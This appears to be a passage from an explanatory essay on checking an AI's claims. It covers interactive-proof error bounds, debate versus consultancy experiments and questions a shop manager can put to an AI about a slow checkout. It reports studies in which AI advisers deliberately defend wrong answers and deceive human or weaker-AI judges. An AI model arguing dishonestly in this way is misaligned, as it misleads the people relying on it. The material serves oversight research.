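A person could check an AI's explanation one detail at a time and accept the claim only after a set number of checks have passed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate what such a rule can guarantee. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. For each check, the person picks a detail, the AI supplies evidence for it, and the person examines that evidence. The person stops without accepting the claim if one check fails or time runs out, but neither outcome shows that the claim is false.

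In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks one at random. If the speaker's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and their panel starts at 10:15, that check fails whatever the AI argues. If the schedule violates at least one of 100 requirements, each check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a violation, so the organizer would need hundreds of checks to pass before accepting the schedule.

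Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always lets a false claim pass. The highest probability that a false claim gets through one check is then

$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$

Suppose *q* is 0.5. If the person never makes a mistake, a false claim passes five checks at most $0.5^5$ of the time, or 3.1%. If the person does each check correctly 98% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is 0.51 and the limit rises to $0.51^5$, or 3.5%. A true claim then passes all five at least $0.98^5$ of the time, or about 90%.

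| Number of checks | Checks carried out correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 5 | 80% | 7.8% | 33% |

More checks catch more false claims but also give true claims more chances to fail. A non-expert who gets one check in five wrong could reject two-thirds of true claims. These figures also assume that the AI always supplies adequate evidence for a true claim. If it did so only 95% of the time, the 90% figure would fall to about 70%.

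The probability that an accepted claim is false depends on the starting odds as well as the 3.5%. If the release is 40 times as likely as the backup beforehand, five passes multiply the odds on the backup by at least 0.90/0.035, or about 26. The odds become 26 to 40, a probability of about 40%. The manager could therefore follow the rule and still accept a claim that is more likely to be false than true.

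Nobody has tested the model on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI questioned another, but without the fixed checks the guarantee requires. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that a stronger model deliberately defended. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the stronger model's wrong first answers and 25% of the correct ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask useful questions, which is also the manager's difficulty.

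### A false cause can pass the same checks

When a claim is about a cause, it is hard to find checks with a low *q*. Suppose the release is to blame and the manager checks five of the AI's statements about the backup. The manager confirms that last night's backup failed, that it restarted at 2:08, that the checkout slowed at 2:10, that a page takes eight seconds, and that requests are piling up. These checks would all pass whichever cause was real, so *q* is 1 for each, and the chance that all five pass is $1^5 = 1$.

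The stock report is a much better check because the two explanations predict different results. In the earlier example, the report would be slow in only 5% of cases if the release were to blame. With *c* at 0.98, a false claim would pass this check at most 6.9% of the time (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). Four checks with a *q* of 0.5 would catch a false claim about as often.

The 6.9% applies only if the release is the real cause. A failing disk would slow the stock report too, and a guarantee has to cover every way the claim could be false. Unlike a conference's requirements, the possible causes of a slow checkout can't all be listed. Randomly ordering the eight periods avoids this problem. Even if the real cause is something nobody has thought of, a harmless backup would match the slow periods perfectly at most once in 70 times.

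The model also assumes that a true claim passes every check the person carries out properly, which is rarely the case for claims about causes. If the backup is to blame, the stock report will still be fast 10% of the time. A manager who ruled out the backup after one failed check would discard the true cause in up to 12% of cases, or 22% with two such checks. Lowering the odds that the claim is true after a failed check makes more sense than rejecting it.

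### One AI or two that disagree

A manager who can't think of a good test might get one from a second AI that argues for the release. Researchers have compared two ways of using AI advisers, called consultancy and debate. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and responds to the person's questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the person decides who is right. In most experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

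In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the advisers could see. When the advisers were people, judges did better with two advisers debating than with a single consultant, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. With AI advisers, debate made no clear difference, partly because the AIs were bad at arguing for wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI advisers. Judges who went wrong with a single consultant had usually failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. Most errors in debates occurred because the adviser defending the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

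*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with strong views about COVID-19. When people who began with the right answer heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific subjects that few people know about, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser.

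| Experiment | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, human advisers (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden text, AI advisers (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden text, more persuasive AI advisers (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science (2026) | 49% | 58% |

The newest result is weaker than it looks. The people who heard debates improved from 41% to 58%, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, that group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the final gap between them could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues got a better result by combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

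The manager should be cautious about letting a weaker AI judge the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI judges did better when the second AI criticised an answer than when it had to defend the opposite one. The manager could likewise ask a second AI what is wrong with the case for the backup.

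A real AI argues for the answer it favours and is usually right, unlike consultants who are wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic situation in their first experiment. Half of the people read AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the AI. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, which was not a clear difference, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

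In the invented record of 1,000 outages, the AI was wrong in 45 of the 105 cases where it rejected the obvious cause, so the manager has more to gain from hearing the other side than someone with an ordinary question does. A debate over whether the backup or the release caused the outage would still leave out the failing disk, and it could hide the possibility that both sides are partly right.

### Questions for the shop's manager

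The manager should first write down which cause they think is most likely and how sure they are, so they can tell later what changed their mind. Then they can ask the AI these questions.

1. "What could make the checkout this slow, apart from the backup and the release?" If the AI adds a failing disk, the manager has another cause to test. If it adds nothing, that shows very little, because the AI may have overlooked the same causes as everyone else.

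2. "What can I look at that would turn out differently for each of these causes?" A good answer names something that the manager can open without help, such as the stock report. If the AI offers only facts that fit every cause, the manager has no useful test and should call an engineer.

3. "How slow should the stock report be if you are right, and what result would count against you?" The manager writes down the answer and then loads the report. A fast report makes the backup much less likely. A slow one counts against the release but leaves both the backup and the failing disk. If the report is fast and the AI now says that this fits the backup after all, the manager should keep to the limit they wrote down and call an engineer.

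4. "What is the best case that the release slowed the checkout, and which records support it?" The manager should ask this in a new conversation, without the first answer. If the AI cites a record that the first answer left out, such as the number of database reads per checkout, an engineer should look at it. A feeble case for the release is only weak evidence for the backup, since the right side sometimes argues badly.

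5. "How many of the seven extra seconds does the backup explain, and how do you know?" If the answer is four, something else is adding three, and the engineers should keep investigating the release. If the AI can't support its figure with a measurement, nobody yet knows whether the backup is the whole cause.

6. "What could go wrong if we paused the backup, and how would we restart it?" The answer helps the manager plan the test, but an engineer should confirm it and do the pausing, because a mistake could ruin the backup. The manager can time the checkout while the engineer pauses and resumes the job.

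Even if every answer supports the backup explanation, the manager may need to consult an engineer before acting. Suppose an engineer's time costs $150 and acting on the wrong cause would cost $3,000 in lost sales. If the engineer would catch the mistake, calling is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong is above 5%. After one slow stock report, there is still a 69% chance that the release, rather than the backup, is to blame. The manager should therefore call, and can save the engineer time by mentioning that the stock report is also slow and asking which program is using the disk.
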